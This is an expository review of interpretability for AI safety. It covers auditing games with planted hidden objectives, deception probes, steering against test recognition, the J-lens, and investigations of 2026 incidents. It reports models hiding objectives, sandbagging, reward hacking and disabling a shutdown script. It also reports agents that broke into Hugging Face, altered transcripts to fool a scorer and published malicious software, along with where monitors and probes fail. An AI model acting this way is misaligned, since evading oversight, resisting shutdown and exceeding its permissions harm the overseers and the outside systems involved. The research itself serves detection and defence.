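Interpretability can detect some misaligned behaviour. It has helped auditors find an objective that researchers had planted in a model, and it has shown that one model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. In larger comparisons, though, methods that use only a model's text have usually done as well or better. There is little evidence that interpretability can detect a hidden objective that nobody planted.

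### A planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes this game, which resembled the one Olah's team had played with image classifiers.

The objective involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. A reward model can have biases, and the trained model's aim was to exploit them, whether or not this helped the user. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the original training worked:

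1. The model trained on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films.
2. Further training taught the model to exploit these biases and to hide its objective.
3. The trainers looked for questions that made the model confess, and trained it to stop confessing.

The second stage left out five biases. In the replication, the model exploited those five as well, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits.

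Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts that made the model write as someone other than the assistant. For example, an auditor could have the model write the user's next message, which could reveal the objective because the trainers had taught only the assistant to hide it.

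This result shows that access matters, but not how much interpretability contributed. The winning teams had both the weights and the data, and someone searching the data may find the invented documents without examining any activations. The sparse autoencoder also had an advantage because its training data included those documents. People cannot play the game twice, because they know the answer after the first attempt.

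AI agents can play the auditing game any number of times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave an agent tools for chatting with the model, searching its data and reading its features. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts. It often fixated on an early guess, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent. They found that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to success. They had also used this game to develop the agent, so it might succeed less often on a new one.

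The replication tested the individual methods on a different model. The original model had revealed information about the biases in 1.2 percent of samples when made to write as the user, and in 11.4 percent when made to describe the assistant in the third person. Both methods almost always failed on the new model. A sparse autoencoder that was not trained on the invented documents still had a feature that was active when the model exploited a bias. But the feature was also active on text about chemistry and other technical subjects, and Sheshadri and colleagues were unsure whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

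### Fifty-six models

Results from a single model are limited evidence of how well a tool works. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* by planting one of 14 behaviours in each copy of a Llama model. The behaviours included flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour by training on either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train each model not to admit to the behaviour.

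An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and most runs added one more tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. The table shows some of the results:

| Tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated writing as the user | 53.2% |
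| Chat and automated openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked only with text. In each case, a second language model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results. The interpretability tool in the last row added a steering vector meant to make the model more honest. The agent did worse with it because the steered models often reported misbehaviour they did not have, and the agent followed these leads.

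The results depended heavily on how the model was trained. The five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent when a model had learned its behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made little difference when a model had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training against confession, they did slightly worse than chat alone. The hardest models had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, and on these no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

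A sparse autoencoder clearly helped in one case. With chat alone, the agent discovered a model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it noticed features for AI governance, asked the model about policy, and discovered the opposition in 8 of 16 runs. But with either of two text tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

On other models, the agent had good evidence but did not use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder displayed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general coding questions. A better investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even when the study appeared, might get more out of the same tools. Measuring what the tools add for human experts would take a controlled study.

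Sheshadri and colleagues also warned that their models may be easier to audit than real ones, because brief training on one behaviour tends to leave clear traces in the activations. The training may also have helped the text tools. Text completion succeeded in over 80 percent of runs on models trained on documents, probably because it prompts a model to continue the kind of text it learned from.

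In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) reported that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic, without flagging either of two harmless ones. This was encouraging, but the saboteurs were not trained to hide, and the exercise tested Anthropic's whole audit rather than interpretability alone.

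*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) challenged a team to work out which of ten models were deliberately underperforming. Studying the models' outputs was not enough to tell. Probes and sparse autoencoders later showed promise, but the researchers tried them only after learning which models were underperforming, and acknowledged that the results were not strong evidence that the tools would have worked without that knowledge.

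### Behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers know the correct answer in an auditing game because they put it there, but they have no such ground truth for real behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Would this change your answer?* by testing predictions, much as Hase and Bansal had done with students.

An AI agent first looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and ran experiments on it. In one case, Google's Gemma model misread a short program that picked random numbers. The names of the program's inputs evidently misled the model, which made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when they were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

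Then they gave a second agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, such as renaming the inputs, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The agent could also use one of three tools that read activations:

- sparse autoencoders
- natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences
- activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations

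None of these tools made the agent's predictions more accurate than they were with the conversation alone. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, and after another model tried overnight to improve how the agent used the tools.

The tools had all helped in earlier auditing games, so success with planted behaviour may not carry over to behaviour that arises by itself. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour but rarely connected them, which is a likely reason for the difference. The natural language autoencoder stated the cause for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

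The experiment had two limitations. The agent could read activations but not alter them, so it could not use steering or other methods that test causes directly. Many of the behaviours were also ordinary mistakes that the model was not concealing, so the conversation may already have contained most of the useful evidence. A model that conceals something would leave less evidence in the text.

### Probes for deception

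Developers who already know what they are looking for can use a probe, which is much simpler. To train one for deception, researchers typically give a model pairs of contrasting instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive, and record its activations in each case. They then fit a linear probe, which scores any new activations a:

score = w · a + b

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that deceptive examples score higher than honest ones. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a simpler version, which sets w to the average deceptive activations minus the average honest ones. It also describes a follow-up probe, in which the researcher asks the model whether its last response was deceptive, fills in "No" as the answer, and reads the activations at that point.

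A probe flags text when its score passes a threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested one on transcripts of AI agents that had sometimes falsified their work. The probe's AUC was 0.979, so a turn or transcript with falsification nearly always scored higher than one without. But it caught only 56.8 percent of the transcripts with falsification when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 2 percent of neutral turns, and only 18.9 percent when it was set to wrongly flag 1 percent.

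The 2% false alarm rate applies to each turn, so the chance of wrongly flagging an agent grows with the number of turns. Suppose a company monitors 1,000 agents that take 20 turns each, and 10 of them falsify something. If false alarms are independent, the probe flags about 330 of the 990 honest agents at least once, and about 6 of the 10 dishonest ones. That may be acceptable if a second check takes little effort, but one alarm is not enough evidence to shut down an agent.

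The probe also read the activations of a different model from the one that was deceiving. Google's Gemini produced the transcripts, and the researchers fed them to GLM-4.7-Flash, whose activations they could record. The probe therefore detected signs of falsification that another model could pick up from the transcript. This is useful for monitoring, but it provides little evidence about whether a probe can find an intention that leaves no trace in the text.

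Probes often perform worse outside the setting they were trained in. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that standard deception probes could rely on accidental patterns and flag honest answers as deceptive. The choice of training instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in performance. Their best general-purpose probe improved the AUC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. They advised organisations to decide which kinds of deception worry them and train a probe for each. This is sensible for known risks, but it doesn't address unknown ones, which were the original reason for looking inside models.

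### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The most persuasive use of interpretability so far has been to answer the narrower question of whether a model behaved well in tests only because it recognised them. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent. But the model was also recognising the tests, and sometimes wrote that it thought it was in one.

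To find out, Anthropic's researchers made the model less able to represent the idea of a test. A steering vector for this purpose comes from comparing two sets of text:

v = average activations for text about tests − average activations for text about real use

The researchers subtract a multiple of the vector v from the model's activations while it runs, then repeat the original tests. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8 percent of the time under this procedure.

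The researchers changed the activations and the behaviour changed too, which is better evidence than finding activations that resemble a thought about testing. The result shows that the score of 0 percent was not a reliable guide to what the model would do if it did not recognise a test. The case was useful even though nobody had a full account of the model, which is partly why it influenced leading teams' priorities.

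The 8 percent rate comes from an altered model that customers do not use, tested in unusual situations designed to tempt it, so it does not show how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use. The vector may also have represented more than test recognition. Text about tests could differ from other text in how much it discusses rules or scrutiny, and removing those ideas might itself make a model behave worse. Subtracting random vectors of the same size can show whether any disturbance would have had the same effect, but not whether this vector represented a second idea. Steering can also create the behaviour it seems to reveal, as when the honesty vector in *AuditBench* produced false confessions.

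Recognising a test may also make a model behave worse. In cybersecurity exercises a year later, Anthropic found that models seemed more willing to do harm when they concluded that their environment was simulated.

### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

Segerie had hoped that people could monitor an AI by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This still works surprisingly often. Monitorability is how well it works, and there are several reasons to expect it to decline.

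A model has to write down only the reasoning steps it cannot complete internally, so a more capable model may be able to leave out more of them. If developers penalise a model for writing about cheating, it may learn to cheat without mentioning it. Written reasoning can also sound sincere but be wrong about what caused the behaviour, like the plausible explanations that worried Jacovi and Goldberg. Karvonen and colleagues ran their search on models that reason in writing and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict from the written reasoning, and some cases where that reasoning was unfaithful.

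Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, are meant to recover what a model leaves out of its output by turning its activations into a paragraph of description. During training, a second model tries to rebuild the activations from the description, which favours descriptions that contain real information. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, the descriptions indicated that the model recognised it was being tested. The descriptions can contain invented details, because the method produces fluent text whether or not it is accurate.

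*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which is designed to find concepts that are ready to appear in a model's output, even if they never do. A language model updates its activations layer by layer, and the last layer's activations determine the next word. The lens estimates which words an earlier layer's activations would tend to make the model output, now or later in the text, and produces only a list of those words.

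It does so with the same kind of derivative as a saliency map. For a layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations h at position t would affect the final layer at that position and every later one, and average the results over positions and 1,000 different texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

The averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one text. To read a particular activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last step:

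lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own table for converting final activations into a score for each word or part of a word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable words are the reading.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the numbers. As it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". When the model received faked search results, the lens showed that it had registered them as suspicious. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and it showed "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code.

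These last two readings are impressive, but the researchers knew what each model had learned. An auditor who didn't know this would see the same words among many others and have to decide which ones mattered. An experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5 produced a stronger result. In some safety tests the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed those concepts from the activations, the model showed harmful tendencies it had not shown before. A different method had therefore also found that recognising a test could hide bad behaviour.

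The lens misses any concept that takes more than one token to express, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It is also designed to find content that a model could output as words, so it may miss processing that never takes that form. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to a few positions in the text that distort the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

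Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights in a commentary published alongside one by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. Gurnee and colleagues compare the readable concepts to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, but *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues that the lens finds something significant whether or not the comparison holds.

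Developers might be tempted to reward models for harmless readings, but training against an internal monitor can make it unreliable.

### What investigators used in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied on text, mainly more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

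The investigators did not list activations among their data. They also could not query the main model or rerun it from a chosen point, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as an internal research prototype that was never meant for release.

The agents' written reasoning still revealed a lot. They wrote openly about cheating, acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and discussed how to alter their own transcripts to fool an automated scorer. Some succeeded on a small scale. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, METR found that an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. There was far too much text for people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and taking the agents' side too readily,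 and could not rule out that it had misled them.

Anthropic had more information when it assessed four incidents of its own in September. In each, a Claude model in a cybersecurity exercise attacked real systems after a set-up mistake left it connected to the internet. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic had accepted this as the explanation in July, but in September it said that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model wrote.

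Much of the evidence against the model's account came from behavioural experiments. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of these results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 percent of its actions. When the researchers edited the transcript to make the surroundings look more real, the model more often acknowledged that they might be real, but carried on at about the same rate. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet.

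The researchers also examined Mythos 5's activations with a natural language autoencoder and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. When the model described its surroundings as simulated, the template lens detected signs of words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions, compared with 8.2 percent in similar text. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real in 44 (19 percent) of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation.

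Anthropic called these results inconclusive on their own and only "weakly suggestive" that the model had unspoken doubts. That seems right, because the difference in the first measurement is small and the second tool's output is sometimes made up. The autoencoder also found signs of rationalising in 4 percent of the model's answers to later questions, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the phrase may only describe the text.

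A comparison with another model was slightly more informative. The autoencoder detected signs of rationalising in 10 of 210 answers where an internal research model said it would stop if its target were real, then carried on. It detected no reliable sign of this in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

The incidents also showed that written reasoning can both help and mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reads transcripts, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, apparently because the reasoning mentioned a simulation. It flagged about 50 percent when the reasoning was removed. The same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if that model had not written about the harm it had caused.

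Anthropic still trusted its interpretability results less than Mythos 5's written reasoning and follow-up answers, which researchers have more experience judging. It had no known correct answers to check any of these methods against. Marks and colleagues could tell the four teams whether they had found the right objective, but nobody can look up what Mythos 5 represented about the internet when it published the package. Anthropic counted agreement between the two activation tools as meaningful evidence, though both could still give wrong readings of the same activations.

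## Why did leading teams set aside complete reverse engineering?

After several years of work, complete reverse engineering still looked far off, and models had begun to show problems that a much less complete understanding could help address. Google DeepMind's team gave both reasons when it announced its change of course in December 2025. Anthropic's team began with these new problems when it explained its own change a year later.

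### Google DeepMind's reasons

Nanda and colleagues thought the field had produced some useful tools for safety, but that all of them relied on very incomplete understanding. They suspected that a network has some readable structure, which explains the broad patterns in its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect its performance. Researchers had made progress on the readable structure but little on the rules of thumb. The team could not rule out that more time would bring progress there too, but no longer thought that safety depended on such progress.

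The models had also changed. Researchers had mostly theorised about models that behave differently when they recognise a test, but in 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this, and Anthropic's researchers partly corrected for it by subtracting one steering vector. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed out that years of work towards near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this correction. His team would once have expected sparse autoencoders to find a better vector, but they did not beat the simple subtraction.

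The team also thought that artificial general intelligence might arrive fairly soon, which counts against research that is slow to produce useful results. They denied that they were trying to prove their worth to Google and said they had a lot of autonomy. Outsiders can't check that, but people with no tie to Google had made similar arguments earlier. The team accepted the charge that they were giving up, but only in the strictly technical sense that they had dropped the goal of complete reverse engineering.

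### How to choose a proxy task

The team had spent the first half of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, but Nanda doubted that he had learned much from it. Nobody knew what a given error meant for anything the team cared about. The team now wanted each project to have a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a long-term safety goal. They call this goal the North Star.

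Nanda used the Sonnet 4.5 case to show how one leads to the other:

1. Start from what has to go right. Developers need to know how a powerful model will behave before they release it.
2. Find an obstacle. A model that recognises tests may behave well only in tests, so the North Star is to make future models believe that nobody is testing them.
3. Pick a version that researchers can attempt now, such as making a current model less aware of tests and measuring whether its behaviour changes.
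4. Ask whether success would really make them believe they were closer to the North Star. If it wouldn't, they need a different task.
5. Try several methods on the task. Making the tests more realistic is an obvious one, but Sonnet 4.5 could recognise text written by a language model, which ruled out most cheap ways of doing it.
6. Look for ways the result could mislead. The vector might stand for fiction in general, for example, and not just for tests.

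The last step matters because people can get very good at a proxy without getting closer to the goal. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that responds only when a model's reasoning includes something as explicit as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss every strategic lie. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

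Some proxy tasks deliberately imitate a future difficulty. People may one day have to study an AI whose outputs are too advanced for them to judge. To practise, researchers could avoid reading a current model's outputs and show them only to a weaker model. Other proxy tasks simply test understanding by having researchers predict what will happen if they alter part of a network, then make the change and check.

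Researchers may still follow their curiosity under these rules. The team suggests exploring for a set period, about two weeks in its own case, and then looking for a task on which the findings make a difference. Researchers can extend the period once. The team also recommends starting somewhere likely to matter, which for it rules out GPT-2 small, the model used in the work on Mary and John, unless there is an unusually good argument for using it.

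The Sonnet 4.5 work is Nanda and colleagues' best example of a proxy task, but it only weakly supports their case because the team behind it doesn't let proxy tasks guide its research. Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work, told them that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way, and that he is wary of focusing on them too much. His team prefers to play around with an interesting behaviour until it understands it. Nanda and colleagues thought, perhaps rightly, that the team was unusually good at this and that most researchers would need stricter limits.

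### Trying the simplest method first

The team's second rule, method minimalism, is to start with the simplest method that might work and move to a more complicated one only if that fails. They adopted it partly because they had noticed that interpretability researchers, themselves included, are drawn to fancy techniques.

They illustrated the rule with an experiment in which a model solved maths problems in a computer terminal, running a command to get each new problem. At some point it learned that running the command again would get it shut down before it had finished. The model could see the shutdown script and sometimes disabled it, as if to protect itself, even after being told to allow the shutdown.

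The team began by reading the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. The model seemed confused because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini complied every time. They stopped there, without examining any activations.

That is good evidence about Gemini, since the behaviour stopped once the conflict was removed, but it doesn't show that other models would respond the same way. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

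Prefilling is almost as simple. A researcher writes the opening of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. Nanda and colleagues found that this was their best method for getting models to reveal secret knowledge. A few months later, it was also among the text tools that did well on AuditBench.

Because so much of their work now used only text, the teams asked whether it was still mechanistic interpretability and concluded that it was something broader. They separated the question of whether researchers use a model's internals from the question of whether they are trying to understand the model, which the name had combined.

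| | Trying to understand the model | Trying to do something else, such as control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Using internals** | tracing circuits | steering, or probes that catch misuse |
| **Using only inputs and outputs** | reading the chain of thought, prefilling | most ordinary machine learning |

Nanda's team had once studied models' internals only to understand how the models worked. It now also uses internals for other purposes, and seeks understanding through methods that don't involve internals. Steering Sonnet 4.5 is an example of using internals for another purpose, because the researchers changed the model's behaviour without needing to know how it recognised a test. Nanda and colleagues had expected work on internals to be inherently more rigorous, but concluded that it wasn't.

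### Critics had asked for this earlier

All of these ideas had appeared before. In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), Räuker, Ho and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works on the insides of neural networks and called the state of interpretability research "largely unproductive". They wanted researchers to diagnose and debug networks and to compare their tools on shared benchmarks, so that the tools would be useful to engineers.

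One of the reviewers, Stephen Casper, took this further in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of posts from February 2023. He complained that researchers judged their explanations by intuition and too often studied toy problems and hand-picked examples. He wanted tests with a known answer, such as hiding a fault in a network to see which tools could find it. He trained two small networks to label their inputs according to secret rules and challenged mechanistic researchers to recover them. Others published solutions within months, so reverse engineering could pass an objective test, at least on very small networks. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* added later that year that most mechanistic work was not yet meant to be useful.

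Nanda and colleagues credit Casper, among others, with making many of their points first. They explain the delay by saying that earlier models were too weak to show the behaviour that matters for safety, which is only partly convincing. It is true of a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, but Casper's tests needed only an ordinary network with a fault, and Olah's team was running a similar exercise with image classifiers by 2019.

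### Anthropic's update

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, by breaking a model into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year, to work that should be useful within 18 months.

Lindsey's most specific reason is that reading what a model writes may stop being enough to monitor it. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, developers will have to monitor activations directly, and Lindsey wants his team to improve, evaluate and deploy tools for doing so.

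He also points to the cybersecurity incidents and to models that tried to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic needs to find out why these things happened and explain them clearly to the public, and this often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. He hopes interpretability will also help the company predict how its training will affect a model's alignment.

These are good reasons to want the tools but weaker reasons to expect them to work, since activation readings gave Anthropic only weak evidence about Mythos 5, and its investigators relied more on text and behaviour.

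The team still does some basic research on how models think and how they generalise, or how training on one set of examples changes a model's behaviour in other situations. Lindsey also describes new work on studying a model at several levels of abstraction. For instance, a study of a model's overall character need not account for every neuron.

### Did they give up too soon?

Richard Ngo, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, doubted the kind of reasoning behind DeepMind's statement. He thought asking how each project would have an impact within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, which mostly come from open-ended curiosity. Newton, for example, could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he invented it. Ngo worried that a generation of safety researchers had stopped aiming for a science of intelligence, though he called DeepMind's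 approach more principled than much of what he was criticising.

Newton's example is subject to survivorship bias, because curious people who found nothing are forgotten. A more recent case gives Ngo some support. *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers noticed that part of Claude's internal computation resembled a well-known model of conscious thought. Following up the resemblance led them to the J-lens, which they used to show that Claude's recognition of a test had masked harmful tendencies. But the researchers did test the lens on practical problems, which is all that DeepMind's rules require of exploratory work. The case therefore shows that curiosity can lead to a safety tool, but not that proxy tasks suppress curiosity.

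Nanda and colleagues conceded that objections like Ngo's might be right, and they disagreed among themselves about how much curiosity-driven work there should be. They were arguing about what the next researcher to join the field should work on, and they thought basic science probably already got more than its share because people found it more appealing. They had no count to support this and admitted that it was hard to tell.

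Another worry is that tools nobody understands will score well on proxy tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that auditing agents did better on an automated benchmark when they had natural language autoencoders. But the autoencoders' descriptions sometimes include made-up details, and the method can't show which part of an activation led to a given description. A team that looks only at the benchmark score could easily stop caring about these problems.

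Leo Gao of OpenAI, speaking for himself, still wants complete reverse engineering. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he argued that researchers were finding ever simpler circuits that remained rigorously faithful, partly by training networks with sparse connections. The first benefit he expected was in debugging, because it is much easier to find what is going wrong when you know the mechanism.

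The shutdown experiment slightly weakens his case, because a few lines of written reasoning were enough to find the bug. The Mythos 5 investigation supports it, because it did not settle whether the model had privately doubted that it was in a simulation. A full account of the mechanism might have answered that. Gao's circuits come from much smaller networks, so it is unclear whether anyone can produce such an account for a model of that size.

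The newest argument that complete reverse engineering is possible comes from an essay Cammarata published in October 2026. He had helped discover a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and cars, which persuaded many researchers that networks mix unrelated concepts. He now thinks they misread the neuron. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he found that it was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

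Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in the new version. His preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, is that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. For this estimate, he counts the two directions in which a neuron can respond as separate neurons.

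If that holds up, it removes one of the main reasons for pessimism. But researchers can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how the network uses it. Suppose a decision depends on 50 neurons, and researchers understand 97 percent of all neurons. If the gaps fall at random, the chance that they understand all 50 is only about 22 percent, and they would still need to work out how the 50 interact. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands under 0.01 percent of a top model's inner workings, and thought the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. His figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because they measure different things.

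### Or too late?

In a comment on DeepMind's statement, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the outcome entirely foreseeable. He said he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of research problems because he doubted it. He made a longer case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), arguing that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. An explanation that short has to leave out exceptions, which are often where the danger is. He also argued that if a paragraph could capture what a model does, developers would not have needed such a big model.

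This is a strong argument against short explanations of whole models, but a weaker one against Olah's original hope, which was for something like the Linux kernel. Nobody can keep the whole kernel in mind, but engineers can search it and check one part at a time.

Hendrycks also listed disappointing results. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did one task, and the components they identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. He concluded that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent". That was a bit too harsh even in May 2025, because sparse autoencoders had already helped auditors look for a planted objective.

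He wanted researchers to work from the top down, as meteorologists do when they study weather systems without tracking every molecule. In practice, this means finding patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthening or weakening them, a method called representation engineering that he had helped develop. The evidence so far supports this approach. The vector that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 is such a pattern, and the subtraction worked four months after his article appeared. His forecast about reverse engineering is harder to judge, because the goal would look out of reach today whether it is impossible or will just take a long time.

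### Should the field be so tied to safety?

Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, is more optimistic about interpretability but less convinced that it should be tied to safety. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, written in August 2025, he said he had no safety success story to point to. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering to its users that year, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, neither step required analysing the model's circuits. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on a huge amount of adversarial behavioural testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for later, when those tests would start to fail.

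He advised the field to diversify away from safety and produce more results that improve models. His examples included a 2013 project in which researchers used a new way of looking inside image networks to build a better classifier.

The tests started to fail sooner than Potts may have expected. Within two months Anthropic had its result on Sonnet 4.5, which is at least close to the success story he was missing, although the method was so simple that the result offers little support for the more elaborate research. Both leading teams have since tied their work more closely to safety. Potts's advice still makes sense for everyone else, since a field justified only by safety will be in trouble if its tools keep performing worse than text-based ones. He also remains unconvinced by the ambitious programme, and dismissed Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch.

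### Six directions at once

Despite the two announcements, part of the field still aims for complete understanding. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues sorted current research into six orientations, one of which is complete understanding.

| Orientation | What it pursues | A possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | safety measures judged by proxy tasks | steering Sonnet 4.5 |
| Ambitious | complete understanding of mechanisms | Gao's sparse circuits |
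| Developmental | how models learn | following neurons through training |
| Across time | what caused a model's behaviour | searching training data for the source of a hidden objective |
| Introspective | models that interpret themselves | natural language autoencoders, which start as copies of the model they describe |
| Automated | discovery on a larger scale, using AI | Anthropic's auditing agents |

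The categories overlap. For example, Cammarata hopes for complete understanding, but much of his evidence comes from watching how neurons grow during training. Barez and colleagues compare the trade-offs and offer a way to choose between orientations for a given problem.

Companies have not converged either. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in late 2026 that OpenAI had talked with Goodfire about buying or working with it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

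## Which early ideas were dropped, and which came back under new names?

Most of the early tests that needed no human participants came back in alignment work. Researchers largely lost interest in people outside the laboratory, such as the applicant who wants to contest a rejection or the user who must decide when to rely on a model.

The table calls an idea "inherited" if later researchers knew the earlier work and built on it, "rediscovered" if they seem to have reached the same method independently, and "similar" if two methods look alike but have different origins. Rediscovery was easy because, as Saphra and Wiegreffe note, popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often began their reading lists on language models with work from 2021 or 2022.

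| Early aim or test | Fate in alignment work | Present counterpart | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambling a network to check its saliency maps | Inherited | Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks, or with random parts | Researchers compare average scores, not individual explanations |
| Control tasks for probes | Inherited | Probes trained on shuffled labels | The controls target new shortcuts, such as position in a text |
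| Concept vectors (TCAV) | Similar | Steering vectors | Researchers change the activations as well as measuring them |
| Simulatability | Probably rediscovered | A language model predicts a neuron's activity from a description | No person takes part, and the target is one neuron |
| Faithfulness of heat maps | Inherited | Faithfulness of chains of thought | The model writes the explanation and reads it while answering |
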